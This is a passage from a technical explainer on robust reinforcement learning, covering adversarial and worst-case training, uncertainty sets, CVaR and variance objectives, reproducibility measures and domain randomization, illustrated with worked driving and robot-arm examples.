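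Later experiments give two reasons for caution. First, a robust method may succeed in a test that ordinary reinforcement learning would also pass. *Robust Predictable Control* (2021) scaled mass and friction by much larger factors than the earlier work whose set-up it followed, because ordinary reinforcement learning already withstood the smaller changes. Second, as with attacks on observations, the return against the training adversary is only an upper limit on the worst-case return. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) froze finished policies and trained a new adversary against each for 200 episodes. RAP, a successor to RARL, had learned to balance a pendulum despite its training adversary, but it failed against the new one.

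### The robust Markov decision process

RARL has no explicit description of the environments it prepares for. The robust Markov decision process starts from one. Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, credit the framework to Iyengar and to Nilim and El Ghaoui, who published it in 2005. For every state s and action a, the designer specifies a set 𝒫(s, a) of possible distributions over the next state, usually all those within some distance of the nominal one. The best worst-case value then obeys a robust version of the Bellman equation:

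V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σₛ′ P(s′) V(s′) ]

The only new part is the minimum, which takes the least favourable distribution in the set for the agent's chosen action. As before, repeatedly applying the right-hand side leads to the correct values. Because the agent knows the true state, it can then take the best action in each state and doesn't need to choose actions at random, which sometimes helped against false observations.

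Researchers call one application of the right-hand side to one state a *backup*. Suppose a car approaching a bend can go fast or slow. Going fast leads to a state worth 10, except that with probability p the car skids into a state worth −50. Going slow leads to a state worth 6. (There is no immediate reward or discounting, and the numbers are invented.) The value of going fast is

(1 − p) × 10 + p × (−50) = 10 − 60p

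In the nominal environment p is 0.05, so fast is worth 7 and the ordinary backup picks it. If the uncertainty set contains every p from 0.05 to 0.15, the worst case for fast is p = 0.15, where it is worth only 1, so the robust backup picks slow and gives the state a value of 6. The choice switches at a p of about 0.067, where 10 − 60p equals 6. The robust backup therefore picks slow whenever the set extends past this point, and extending the set further doesn't change this choice.

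The equation can treat each state and action separately only if the uncertainty set is *rectangular*, meaning that it is the product of the separate sets 𝒫(s, a). The choice of distribution for one state and action then doesn't restrict the choice for another. Without this property, the worst distribution at the bend and the worst one at the next junction might not be possible together, in which case looking at each separately wouldn't find the worst case.

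Real physics is seldom rectangular, since a car's mass stays the same from one place to the next. Suppose a car of unknown weight crosses a windy bridge, where a heavy car is steadier, and then climbs a hill, where a light one is quicker. Driving fast earns 10 on the bridge if the car is heavy and 0 if it is light, and the reverse on the hill. Driving slowly earns 4 on each. Driving fast throughout therefore earns 10 whatever the car weighs, while driving slowly earns 8. But a rectangular set allows the car to be light on the bridge and heavy on the hill, which is impossible. Driving fast then has a worst case of 0, so the robust policy drives slowly. Tessler and colleagues point to work by Mannor and colleagues that allows some coupled sets, though only for problems small enough to list every state in a table.

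### Replaced actions and disturbed actions

The framework also doesn't specify how to choose the sets. Tessler and colleagues avoid this choice by letting an adversary interfere with the agent's actions. In each of their two criteria, a single number α between 0 and 1 sets the adversary's strength.

Under the *probabilistic* criterion, the adversary takes over with probability α at each step and performs whatever action it likes. Under the *noisy* criterion, it interferes at every step, and the machine carries out the mixture

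(1 − α) × (agent's action) + α × (adversary's action)

Suppose a car's pedal command ranges from −1 for full braking to 1 for full throttle. The agent chooses 0.6, the adversary chooses −1, and α is 0.1. Under the probabilistic criterion, the car receives 0.6 on about 90% of steps and −1 on the rest. Under the noisy criterion, it receives 0.44 on every step. The average command is 0.44 in both cases, but a policy that handles one pattern may not handle the other. Tessler and colleagues relate the probabilistic criterion to abrupt events, such as someone shoving a robot, and the noisy criterion to a constant opposing force or a robot that is heavier or lighter than expected.

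The two criteria also differ in whether the agent may need to randomise. Under the probabilistic criterion, the agent always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, because the machine performs either the agent's action or the adversary's, and the adversary gains nothing from anticipating what the agent will do. Under the noisy criterion, the two actions combine, and the agent may do better to randomise so that the adversary can't tailor its disturbance. The probabilistic criterion is a special case of the robust Markov decision process, with a rectangular uncertainty set. The set contains the distributions in which, with probability α, the next state follows from some other action.

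That set excludes anything the agent could not bring about by its own actions. At the bend, the adversary does the most harm by replacing fast with slow. With α at 0.1, going fast is still worth 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 6 = 6.9, and it remains the better choice for any α below 1. This training would not prepare the car for a road where skids are more frequent. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't handle every kind of worst case, and they present this as a trade-off for not having to specify an uncertainty set.

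Their experiments used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm for continuous actions, and tested the policies on robots with unfamiliar masses and with random actions substituted for the agent's. In most environments both criteria beat ordinary DDPG, even without perturbation. But the physical analogies did not reliably predict which criterion would work best. On Hopper, the probabilistic criterion did better than the noisy one, although the tuning tests there changed the robot's mass, which the noisy criterion is supposed to handle especially well. On the inverted pendulum, the probabilistic criterion did worse than no robust training. Tessler and colleagues suggest that their settings, tuned on Hopper, may not suit the pendulum, or that the adversary was too strong for the task.

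Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, use a more literal form of disturbance. The adversary adds δ to the agent's action, and no component of δ may exceed ε. They don't train an adversary, which would need extra runs of the robot. Instead they put the worst disturbance into the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[ min over δ of Q(s′, a′ + δ) ]

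where Q is the value of taking action a in state s, and a′ is the next action. This too converges for a fixed policy, but in practice a neural network estimates Q and a gradient search looks for δ, so the guarantee no longer strictly applies. The search can miss the worst disturbance, just as it can miss the worst false observation.

### Wasserstein sets and a second look at RARL

Abdullah, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning*, return to uncertainty sets and let the adversary control the simulator's settings, such as limb density and floor friction. They limit the adversary using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. A small limit therefore allows the simulator to be often slightly wrong or occasionally very wrong, but not often very wrong. Limiting the distance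 for every state and action would impose infinitely many constraints, so the method limits the average distance.

In each round, the algorithm first searches for the settings within the budget that most reduce the current policy's return. It treats the simulator as a black box, trying small random changes to the settings and estimating from the returns which direction lowers them most. It then uses PPO to improve the policy in the simulator with those settings. In an earlier version, the adversary was a neural network that could change the physics in ways the simulator's settings did not allow, and it produced pendulums whose angle changed while their angular velocity did not. Restricting the adversary to the simulator's settings ensures that the worst case is physically possible.

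Abdullah and colleagues argue that papers on robust methods rarely compare them with one another. Most show only that their method beats ordinary reinforcement learning, which is easy because ordinary agents aren't trained to be robust. In their own comparison, RARL did better than some of the more recent methods meant to replace it, and they found the probabilistic criterion of Tessler and colleagues "lacking in robustness". Their own method outperformed both on a pendulum with pole lengths from 0.3 to 3, and on Hopper and Walker2d with altered torso densities.

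The team that ran the comparison had an interest in the outcome, although it used the settings that the original papers recommended. The comparison may also have measured the underlying learning algorithms as much as the definitions of robustness, which could explain the result for the probabilistic criterion. Tessler and colleagues built their method on DDPG, whereas RARL uses TRPO and the Wasserstein method uses PPO. An appendix reports that ordinary DDPG failed after even minor changes in pole length, while TRPO and PPO kept the maximum return of 1,000 over a broad range.

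In a further experiment, training with an adversary also prepared the agent for changes the adversary could not make, at least within one simulator. The adversary could alter only friction and torso density in training, but the test covered 1,000 robots with every setting changed (11 settings for Hopper and 21 for HalfCheetah). The robust Hopper policy's returns clustered around 3,000 and those of ordinary PPO around 1,000. Returns rose further when the adversary could alter every setting in training.

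### KL sets and learning from recorded data

All of these methods need a simulator or a robot to practise on. *DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a robust policy from a fixed set of recorded transitions. It builds on soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that rewards the agent for keeping its actions somewhat random. For each state and action, the uncertainty set contains every distribution P whose Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the nominal distribution P₀ is at most δ (here a radius, not a disturbance to an action). The divergence is the average, under P, of ln(P/P₀). It is zero if the two distributions agree and grows as P gives more weight to outcomes that are unlikely under P₀.

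A search over every such distribution would be hopeless, but there is an equivalent formula that uses only the nominal one:

worst-case average of V = max over β ≥ 0 of [ −β ln E₀(exp(−V/β)) − βδ ]

E₀ is the average under P₀, so the search is now over a single number β. At the bend, raising p from 0.05 to 0.15 corresponds to a δ of about 0.070. The best β is then close to 50, and the formula gives 1, which matches the direct calculation.

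Solving for β separately at every state and action would still be slow, so Cui and colleagues train one function that gives β for any state and action. The formula also takes the logarithm of an average over next states, but the recordings usually contain only one next state for a given state and action, and the logarithm of one sample is a biased estimate of the logarithm of an average. They therefore train a generative model on the recordings to produce additional plausible next states.

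On five continuous-control tasks, the method's average reward under common perturbations was up to 9.8 times that of ordinary soft actor-critic. The highest ratio depends partly on how badly soft actor-critic did. Training took over 80 percent less time than with robust fitted Q-iteration, an earlier robust method for recorded data. The convergence proof covers only a finite number of actions, although the tasks have continuous actions.

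If the nominal distribution gives an outcome probability zero, so does every distribution in a KL set, however large δ is, because any distribution that makes the outcome possible has infinite divergence from the nominal one. At the bend, a nominal p of 0 would stay at 0. A KL set can therefore make a known kind of accident more frequent but can't introduce a new one. This limitation matters for driving, particularly when the nominal model comes from recordings with no accidents. A Wasserstein set can include new outcomes if they are close enough to the old ones.

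Dam and colleagues extend robust planning to Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move by simulating many possible futures. Each node in the tree stores a worst-case value over transitions and rewards, which may both vary within KL, Wasserstein or other sets. After n simulated futures, the error in the value at the root shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the same rate as for ordinary tree search. The method worked in a betting game and on a small grid of slippery ice, but it was not tested on a robot.

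### How much caution to buy

Worst-case training can reduce an agent's performance by guarding against conditions the agent never meets. At the bend, the robust policy gives up 1 point per pass if p is 0.05 and saves 5 if p is 0.15. An engineer who thinks p is one of these two values should therefore prefer the robust policy only if the higher value has a probability of more than one in six. The minimum in the Bellman equation does not depend on these probabilities. On Hopper and Walker2d, Abdullah and colleagues observed this loss as a trade-off between performing well across many bodies and optimally on one.

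Worst-case training doesn't always lower returns in the absence of disturbances. Some RARL policies, and most of those that Tessler and colleagues trained, had higher returns than ordinary ones even under those conditions. Tessler and colleagues think the adversary may act as a form of regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training conditions too closely. Its disturbances also make the agent try actions it would otherwise have missed. These benefits depend on imperfect learning, because an agent that had already found the best policy for the nominal environment could not gain anything there from an adversary.

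Where robustness reduces ordinary performance, the designer can choose how much loss to accept. Nie and colleagues train the policy on ω times its ordinary value plus (1 − ω) times its value against the adversary. When an update that improves one value would harm the other, their version for deterministic policies removes the conflicting part of each update.

The size of the set is harder to justify. Abdullah and colleagues found that a larger Wasserstein budget widened the range of bodies on which a policy did well, but the right budget depends on how wrong the simulator is, which can't be learned from the simulator itself. Tessler and colleagues see it as a major advantage that their criteria need only α, but they chose α by testing policies on Hoppers with altered masses. For the probabilistic criterion, values between 0.1 and 0.15 worked best. An engineer who tunes α this way must already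 have some idea of the range of masses to expect.

A set defined by a physical quantity is easier to justify because people can measure its limits, for example by weighing the car with and without its passengers. Distances between distributions are harder to relate to everyday experience. At the bend, a δ of 0.070 lets p reach 0.15, but the policy already switches from fast to slow at a δ of about 0.0027. Few engineers could judge which value of δ is more realistic.

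The engineer can work backwards from the decision by enlarging the set until the policy changes, then asking whether the real system might lie beyond that point. Here the question is whether cars skid at this bend more than 6.7 percent of the time. If the true rate is 5 percent, the engineer needs about 700 passes on the real road for the difference to reach two standard errors.

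## Low variance as robustness

The robust methods described so far compare a policy's mean returns in different environments. Some engineers also call a policy robust if its returns in a single environment hardly differ from one episode to the next. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) illustrates the appeal of consistency with a robot that cooks breakfast. One version makes a superb breakfast on 85 percent of mornings and burns the eggs on the rest, while another makes a decent breakfast every day. The two have the same mean return, but most people would probably prefer the consistent one.

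Flageat and colleagues call this property *policy reproducibility* and define it as the spread of a policy's returns over many runs. They distinguish it from robustness, which they define as maintaining performance when the noise differs from the noise in training. Their own tests use the same noise as in training. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) argues that the two ideas are closer than this distinction suggests, because aversion to one kind of risk is mathematically equivalent to robustness against one kind of adversary.

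### The reproducibility study

A few extreme episodes can dominate the standard deviation, so Flageat and colleagues mainly use the *median absolute deviation* (MAD). To compute it, one finds the median return, works out how far each return lies from it, and takes the median of those distances. They also report the *interquartile range* (IQR), the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. To compare policies, they use a *lower confidence bound*:

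LCB = mean return − c × spread

where the user chooses c according to how much return a reduction in spread is worth.

The experiments used the simulated robots Ant and HalfCheetah and four learning algorithms. Soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3 learn from the reward at each step. Evolution strategies (ES) run many slightly altered copies of the policy for whole episodes, then shift its weights towards the copies that did best. R-ES, a variant the team introduced, gives equal weight to a high mean return and a low standard deviation over 32 runs. Every test had random starting states, and some added noise to the actions, observations, rewards or network weights. For each condition, the team trained ten policies with each algorithm, then ran each policy for 256 episodes.

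The table gives the mean return for some of these conditions, with the MAD in brackets. Each mean covers the ten policies, excluding the highest and lowest quarters.

| Robot and added noise | SAC | TD3 | ES | R-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, none | 7,269 (1.70) | 4,796 (0.74) | 5,306 (0.31) | 5,156 (0.11) |
| Ant, observations | −184 (56.34) | 158 (143.77) | 4,594 (0.72) | 4,644 (0.15) |
| Ant, weights | −537 (1.74) | −429 (1.20) | −18 (0.02) | 6 (0.00) |
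| HalfCheetah, none | 5,656 (150.87) | 3,400 (100.32) | 2,457 (154.06) | 2,450 (100.33) |
| HalfCheetah, weights | −208 (125.78) | 315 (174.45) | 1,562 (200.30) | 2,828 (134.96) |

On Ant, the two evolutionary methods had the smallest spread under every kind of noise. Flageat and colleagues suggest that ES favours reproducible policies because it optimises the average return of the altered copies, and that this also keeps it away from policies with higher but less reliable returns. On HalfCheetah, however, TD3 had a lower MAD than ES in four of the five conditions, which contradicts their description of ES policies as consistently more reproducible. Aiming for a low spread usually didn't reduce returns compared with plain ES, since R-ES had the higher mean return in eight of the ten conditions. The clearest loss of return was relative to SAC, which had much higher returns on both robots without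 added noise.

Whether that sacrifice is worthwhile depends heavily on the measure of spread. On Ant without added noise, R-ES has a better LCB than SAC only if c exceeds about 1,300 when the MAD measures the spread. In an appendix that uses the standard deviation instead, the threshold is about 2.8. The SAC policies had a MAD of 1.70 but a standard deviation of roughly 770, so most of their returns were almost identical and a minority were far from the rest.

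MAD can miss the failures that make people want a reproducible policy. If the first breakfast robot's good breakfasts are all equally good, its MAD is zero because more than half of its returns equal the median, and its IQR is also zero. The policy that always merges is also perfectly reproducible by both measures, although it earns 10 in only 80 percent of episodes and crashes in the rest, earning −100.

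The standard deviation does reflect such crashes if any occur during the test. When the sensor is wrong at random 5 percent of the time, policy G crashes in 1 percent of episodes, so a test of 256 episodes has about an 8 percent chance of containing no crashes. If the crash rate were one in 10,000, that chance would be over 97 percent.

Flageat and colleagues also measured how much the robot's behaviour varied between episodes, using the time each foot spent on the ground. Two episodes can have the same return but different movements, and someone who works beside a robot may depend on its movements being predictable. R-ES did well on this measure too, although it optimised only the returns.

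### Other quantities called variance

Papers that report lower variance may be referring to any of four quantities:

- the returns of one fixed policy across episodes
- the estimates that several networks give for the value of the same action
- the performance of policies from separate training runs
- random errors in the gradients or target values from which an algorithm learns

The reproducibility study examines the returns of a fixed policy, which are also what the owner of a finished car experiences. The other quantities are less directly relevant to deployment.

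An *ensemble* is a group of networks that learn the same task. An ensemble penalty scores each action by the average of the networks' estimates minus a multiple of the estimates' standard deviation, which discourages the agent from choosing actions the networks disagree about. (A later section describes a racing car trained this way.) Close agreement usually means that the networks had plenty of relevant data. But networks trained on a million merges with the faulty sensor would agree that G is worth about 7.5, even though individual returns range from 10 to −100. Networks that learn from the same data can also agree on a wrong estimate for an unfamiliar road.

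Training runs differ because each starts from its own *seed*, a number that determines the initial weights and other random choices. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman et al., 2019) measures variability within a training run, between runs, and between episodes of a finished policy. It uses the interquartile range (IQR) for the width of the distribution and conditional value at risk (CVaR) for the lower tail, since the IQR leaves out the tails. Between runs, CVaR is the average final performance of the worst runs. In tests on continuous-control tasks and 60 Atari games, the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable.

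These measures help a developer choose an algorithm with a low spread between runs. A company that retrains its policy with such an algorithm can expect another of similar quality. But the policies could all be equally unsafe, for example if each of ten crashes in one merge out of a hundred. Conversely, a company that trains 20 policies of very uneven quality can test them all and deploy the best.

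*Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) distinguishes the reliability of training, measured by the IQR across runs, from the risk after training, measured by the CVaR over episodes of each finished policy. *Neetyabhas* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to public policy in simulated populations, measures how much rewards fluctuate within training. They fluctuated more for the algorithms that account for uncertainty than for plain TD3. Such fluctuations matter if the agent learns in the real world, but they do no harm in a simulator, and they don't show that the finished policies are less dependable.

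Errors in learning targets are the furthest removed from deployment. Deep Q-learning (DQN) fits a network to the target

r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

where an earlier copy of the network supplies Q. Any error in that copy enters the target, and further updates carry it from state to state. Anschel, Baram and Shimkin (2016), in *Averaged-DQN*, calculate how the errors add up along a chain of states under a fixed policy. If the errors are independent and each has variance σ², the estimate for the first state has variance σ²(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …), which is about 50σ² for a long chain with γ = 0.99. The maximum in the target then adds an upward bias, because it tends to select actions whose values the network has overestimated.

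Averaged-DQN computes the target from the average of the last K copies of the network. In the chain, this reduces the variance to less than 1/K of its former size. The next table gives the mean score over seven training runs on three Atari games, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Game | DQN | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 15 | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 245 (125) | 382 (20) | 382 (24) | – | 2 |
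| Seaquest | 3,775 (1,576) | 5,740 (665) | 9,962 (1,947) | 10,475 (2,927) | 68 |
| Asterix | 196 (80) | 6,960 (999) | 8,008 (244) | 8,365 (619) | 210 |

Averaging improved the scores in all three games. Anschel and colleagues also report less variability between runs, but this is clear only in Breakout. In Seaquest, the standard deviation at K = 15 was nearly twice that of DQN. In Asterix, DQN had the smallest standard deviation, but its average score was below that of random play.

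This is partly because spread tends to grow with performance, so Chan and colleagues recommend dividing spread by performance. DQN's standard deviation is 42 percent of its mean in Seaquest and 41 percent in Asterix. At K = 15, the figures are 28 percent in Seaquest and 7 percent in Asterix.

Gradient estimates can also be noisy. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, point out that REINFORCE, an early algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, has high-variance gradient estimates. They mention the *advantage*, the value of an action minus the value of the state, as an alternative to the raw action value. Less noise in gradients or targets can lead to a better policy, but this noise exists only during training, and the returns of the finished policy may vary a lot or a little.

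### Mean-variance and CVaR

To reduce the spread of returns directly, a designer can train the policy on the score from the merging example, the mean return minus λ times the variance. Researchers call this a *mean-variance objective*. Variance has the drawback of counting good surprises as well as bad ones. CVaR at level α avoids this by averaging only the worst fraction α of episodes. Chow and colleagues give an equivalent formula for costs. For returns, with R as the return of an episode, it becomes

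CVaR = max over w of [ w − (1/α) × average of max(w − R, 0) ]

With 5 percent random sensor errors, the worst 5 percent of policy G's episodes consist of the 1 percent that end in a crash and another 4 percent in which the car waits and earns 4. Their average is

(0.01 × (−100) + 0.04 × 4) / 0.05 = −16.8

The formula gives the same answer at w = 4, since 4 − 1.04/0.05 = −16.8.

Which policy ranks higher depends on α. G's CVaR is −100 at a level of 1 percent, −6.4 at 10 percent and 7.52, the ordinary mean, at 100 percent. Policy W always earns 4, so its CVaR is 4 at every level. G has the higher CVaR only when the average covers at least the worst 41 percent of episodes.

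### The difficulty of deciding step by step

Ordinary reinforcement learning can break a long problem into single decisions because the best plan from any state stays the best whatever happened earlier. Mean-variance objectives lack this property. Suppose a taxi driver's first fare pays 10 or 0 with equal probability. The driver then returns to the rank, where a passenger offers a second trip for 2. (The numbers are invented, and λ is 0.2.)

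| Plan for the second trip | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Mean − 0.2 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 12 or 2 | 7 | 25 | 2 |
| Accept only after earning 0 | 10 or 2 | 6 | 16 | 2.8 |
| Never accept | 10 or 0 | 5 | 25 | 0 |

At the start of the day, the best plan is to refuse the second trip after a good first fare, because refusing brings the two totals closer together. At the rank, however, accepting brings a certain 2 and refusing a certain 0, so a driver who applies the same objective to the remaining income will abandon the plan and accept.

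The driver also needs to remember the first fare, since the rank and the offer are the same in both cases. A policy that depends only on the current state can score no more than 2. The best-scoring plan is hard to defend as cautious, because always accepting never earns less than this plan and earns more half the time.

The source of the trouble is that the variance of a whole episode has two parts:

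variance of R = average variance within branches + variance of the branches' averages

A *branch* here is everything that can follow one outcome of the first step. The second part depends on how the branches compare, so optimising each branch separately cannot minimise the total. In the taxi example, there is no variance within the branches, so the whole penalty comes from the difference between them.

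CVaR never ranks a policy above one that does better in every case, but it is also hard to optimise step by step. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that the principle behind the usual Bellman equations fails for CVaR. One remedy is to add the return so far to the state, which would let the driver's policy depend on the first fare. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) reports that researchers consider this inefficient because the added quantity is continuous and has no fixed limits.

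Chow and colleagues instead added a risk level between 0 and 1, which changes during the episode, and presented an algorithm that was supposed to find the best policy for every starting level at once. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gave a counterexample in which the algorithm estimates a CVaR of 100 for its chosen action, while the true value is 0.

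Godbout and Durand attribute the failure to the method's value function, which is an upper bound on the policy's CVaR, so its errors are always optimistic. They also construct a problem in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for all starting risk levels, so a better algorithm of the same type wouldn't help. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest. These problems don't affect measuring a finished policy's CVaR, which only requires running enough episodes to average the worst of them.

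### From spread to worst cases

−16.8 already appeared in the merging example as G's mean return when an adversary always falsifies the sensor. The two values match because, as Chow and colleagues prove, a policy's CVaR at level α equals its worst-case mean return against an adversary who may multiply the probability of any episode by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1.

At α = 0.05, the adversary can multiply probabilities by up to 20. The sensor is normally wrong in 5 percent of episodes, so the adversary can make it wrong in all of them. G then crashes whenever the gap is small, which happens in 20 percent of episodes, and otherwise earns 4. The adversary cannot make crashes any more likely, because their original probability was 0.01 and 20 times that is 0.2.

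In longer tasks, the limit applies to the whole episode. An adversary with a multiplier of 20 who makes one event four times as likely has a multiplier of only 5 left for the rest of the episode. The rectangular sets of the previous section have no shared limit, so the adversary can choose the worst case at every step. Chow and colleagues regard their version as much less conservative for this reason.

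One experiment tested the algorithm on a simulated vehicle crossing a map with 80 obstacles. Each move cost 1, hitting an obstacle cost 40 and ended the trip, and 5 percent of moves went in a random direction. The researchers trained one policy to minimise mean cost and another to minimise CVaR at a level of 0.11. They then moved each obstacle to a neighbouring square with probability 0.5 and ran both policies 400 times without retraining. The mean-cost policy failed more than 120 times and the CVaR policy 5 times. On successful trips, the CVaR policy's average cost was about 4 percent higher than the mean-cost policy's.

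This is good evidence that caution about random moves can also protect a vehicle from an inaccurate map. The protection probably came from the CVaR policy choosing routes with more room around the obstacles. The theorem doesn't explain it, because the theorem covers only errors that multiply the training map's probabilities. On that map, the probability of hitting an obstacle in an empty square was zero, and multiplying zero leaves it at zero.

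Variance has a similar link to worst cases. Take the previous section's formula for the worst-case mean over a KL set, apply it to the returns of whole episodes, and call the radius of the set ρ. When ρ is small, the best β is large, and the formula is close to

max over β of [ mean − variance/(2β) − βρ ]

The maximum is at β = √(variance/(2ρ)), which gives

worst-case mean ≈ mean − √(2ρ × variance)

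For G in the nominal environment, the mean is 8.8 and the variance is 5.76. With ρ = 0.02, the worst-case mean is about 8.8 − 0.48 = 8.32 (8.30 by exact calculation). The adversary lowers the mean by raising the probability of a small gap from 20 to about 28 percent. Among policies with the same mean, the one with the lowest variance is therefore the most robust to small changes of this kind.

The right-hand side has the same form as the lower confidence bound, with the standard deviation as the measure of spread and c = √(2ρ). A radius of 0.02 corresponds to a c of 0.2. In their appendix, Flageat and colleagues use a c of 2, which corresponds to a radius of 2, far too large for the approximation to hold.

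Rare disasters also make the approximation unreliable. With 5 percent sensor errors, G's variance is about 123, and the formula gives a worst-case mean of about 5.3 for ρ = 0.02, while the exact figure is about 4.7. The formula overestimates the worst-case mean because it uses only the mean and variance of G, whereas the adversary mainly makes the crashes more likely.

### Reliably bad policies and missing conditions

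One objection to treating low variance as a form of robustness is that a policy can be reliably bad. For example, the Ant policies that R-ES trained with noisy weights had a mean return of 6, compared with about 5,000 for R-ES under the other kinds of noise, and a MAD of 0.00. Because there was no spread to penalise, their LCB was 6 for every value of c. They still ranked first because the other three algorithms had negative returns.

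The objection rules out using any measure of spread on its own. It is weaker against CVaR, which is an average return and so is low whenever all the returns are low. The LCB also includes the mean, but a policy may rank well only because the alternatives are weak, as the Ant policies show, so an engineer still needs to set a minimum acceptable return.

A more serious problem is that performance measured in one environment may not predict performance in another. With a perfect sensor and a dry road, G's worst 5 percent of episodes average 4, the same as W's. Sensor errors and wet roads have zero probability in that environment, so neither CVaR nor a KL set accounts for them. But G earns −16.8 against an adversary who controls the sensor, and W earns −20 on a wet road.

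This changes if those conditions occur during training, even rarely. Suppose 2 percent of episodes take place on a wet road, still with a perfect sensor. W earns −20 in those episodes, and its CVaR at 5 percent falls from 4 to −5.6. G earns −20 only when the road is wet and the gap is small, which happens in 0.4 percent of episodes, so its CVaR, which was also 4 on the dry road, falls to 2.08.

More generally, if a condition accounts for at least a fraction α of the episodes, the policy's mean return under that condition can't be lower than its CVaR at level α, because considering only those episodes multiplies their probabilities by at most 1/α. A CVaR of −5.6 at 5 percent therefore guarantees a mean return of at least −5.6 in any kind of weather or traffic that makes up at least 5 percent of the episodes, but not on the wet road, which makes up only 2 percent. To cover the wet road, the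 engineer would have to lower α to 2 percent, where W's CVaR is −20, or include more wet roads in the simulator.

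## Transfer from simulator to machine

Adding wet roads to the simulator is a simple case of domain randomization, which engineers use mainly to narrow the sim-to-real gap. *How Simulation Helps Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Li et al., 2023) traces this gap, for self-driving cars, to differences in lighting, textures, vehicle dynamics and the behaviour of other road users. The idea behind domain randomization is that if the simulator's settings vary widely enough, the real world will fall within their range.

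When the settings are physical quantities such as mass and friction, researchers speak of *dynamics randomization*. The objective is the expected return over a distribution of simulators:

max over π of the average over μ of J(π, μ)

Here μ is one complete list of simulator settings, drawn from a distribution the designer chooses, and J(π, μ) is the expected return of policy π under those settings. A robust Markov decision process would replace the average over μ with a minimum over the same range, so how often each setting came up would no longer matter.

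### A robot arm and a puck

*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) reported an early test on a real machine. A seven-joint robot arm had to push a puck to a random target on a table. The reward was 0 when the puck was within 7 cm of the target and −1 otherwise. All training took place in simulation, and the program drew new random physical parameters at the start of every episode. Each link and joint had its own values, which brought the total to 95 parameters.

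| Setting | Range in training |
|---|---|
| Mass of each link of the arm | 0.25 to 4 times the default |
| Damping of each joint | 0.2 to 20 times the default |
| Gains of the arm's controller | 0.5 to 2 times the default |
| Puck mass | 0.1 to 0.4 kg |
| Puck friction | 0.1 to 5 |
| Puck damping | 0.01 to 0.2 Ns/m |
| Table height | 0.73 to 0.77 m |
| Average extra delay between actions | 1 to 8 milliseconds |

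The real puck weighed about 0.2 kg. The program drew masses, friction, damping and gains on a logarithmic scale, so a link was equally likely to be lighter or heavier than the default. If it had drawn uniformly from 0.25 to 4 times the default, only a fifth of the links would have been lighter. It also added random noise to every reading at every step.

The right push depends on friction, which the policy could infer from recent motion but not from the positions and speeds at one moment. For example, a puck that slides less far than expected probably has more friction. The policy therefore needed a memory, so Peng and colleagues used a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. A second network, which estimated values during training, also received the true settings. These are available only in a simulator, but the finished policy doesn't need the second network.

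| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the arm | Trials on the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Last eight states and actions as input | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| No memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No memory, trained without randomization | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Even so few trials show clearly that randomization helps, but it is less certain that recurrent memory helps on the real arm. The recurrent policy succeeded in 25 of 28 trials and the policy given eight past steps in 14 of 20, a difference of 19 percentage points with a standard error of about 12. The simulated learning curves are better evidence for memory, because Peng and colleagues trained four policies of each kind, and the recurrent ones learned faster and ended with higher success rates.

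The team also trained recurrent policies with one setting held fixed. Success on the arm fell to 64 percent with fixed link masses, 48 percent with fixed puck friction, 29 percent with a fixed delay between actions, and 25 percent without noise in the sensor readings. Resistance to random sensor noise therefore helped the policy transfer, although many researchers treat noise resistance and transfer as separate kinds of robustness. The full policy still succeeded 91 percent of the time with a packet of crisps stuck to the bottom of the puck, a change the team had not simulated.

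### Between the average and the worst case

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) maximises the average return over only the worst fraction ε of the simulators, because a policy with a high average over all simulators can still fail in some of them. This is CVaR applied to simulators instead of episodes. With ε = 1 the objective is the ordinary average, and as ε approaches zero it approaches the worst case.

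The example of the bend from the section on altered physics shows how the choice affects a policy. Going fast is worth 10 − 60p, where p is the probability of a skid, and going slow is worth 6. Suppose the designer draws p uniformly from 0 to b.

| Objective | Value of going fast | The policy goes slow if b exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all simulators | 10 − 30b | 13.3% |
| Average over the worst tenth of simulators | 10 − 57b | 7.0% |
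| Worst simulator | 10 − 60b | 6.7% |

If cars really skid 5 percent of the time and a designer extends the range to 15 percent to be safe, all three objectives produce a slow policy, which loses one point on every pass. Randomization can therefore make a policy overly cautious even when the objective is a plain average, although the range has to be about twice as wide as it does for a worst-case objective.

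In practice, each update of EPOpt has three steps:

1. Draw a batch of simulators and run the policy once in each.
2. Keep only the runs whose returns fall in the lowest fraction ε.
3. Improve the policy using those runs.

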